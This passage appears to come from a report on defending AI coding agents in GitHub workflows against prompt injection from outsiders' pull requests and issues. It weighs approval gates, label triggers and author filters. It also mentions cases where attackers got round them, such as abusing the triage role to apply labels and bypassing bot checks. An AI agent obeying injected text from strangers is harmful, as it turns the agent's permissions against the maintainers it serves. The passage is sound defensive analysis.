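Approving items individually suits small projects, where it takes little time. GitHub can also require approval before an outsider's pull request starts any workflow. Isbarov and colleagues note that no attack can work until a maintainer gives approval, but that approval doesn't restrict the agent or sanitize the text.

OWASP suggests that maintainers include the commit's unique identifier in their approval comment, to tie the approval to one exact version of the code. It also suggests starting workflows with labels, reasoning that only people with write access can apply them. But GitHub's triage role can apply labels too, and Jha's attack relied on this.

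### Are gates essential or false comfort?

The main argument that gates are essential comes from GitHub Next, which says maintainers can't personally vet everything an agent reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* likewise favours separating text by source over inspecting its wording, because inspection guarantees nothing. Robinson's advisory on the hackerbot-claw attacks also recommended author checks. The GitInject results partly support this position, since two attacks got past the three measures that sacrifice less usefulness, and the author filter stopped both.

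Wiz provides much of the evidence for the opposite case. Besides bypassing the bot checks, Wiz found unsafe configurations in projects with more than 200,000 stars combined, so a project could believe it had a working gate when it did not. OWASP's warning about the harmless first fix applies even when the check works. Isbarov and colleagues add that an author filter protects a reviewer by refusing service and doesn't make the reviewer harder to fool. David C also prioritizes limiting the agent's powers.

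The practical disagreement is over how much a project should rely on its gate, and none of these critics says that projects should remove theirs. Suppose a gate stops 90% of attacks, and its owner therefore feels safe giving the agent permissions that make a successful attack ten times as damaging. The expected damage is then the same as before the gate was added, and the agent can no longer read text from strangers. Nobody has measured how often developers grant extra permissions because they have a gate.

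Before adding a gate, a project could ask whether it would accept the damage the agent could do if one hostile message got through. If so, as with the labelling agent, a gate mainly saves money and reduces noise, and may not be worth the useful reports it hides. If not, the project should first remove any permissions the agent doesn't need. A gate is most valuable when the agent still needs a dangerous permission, such as changing code, to do its job.
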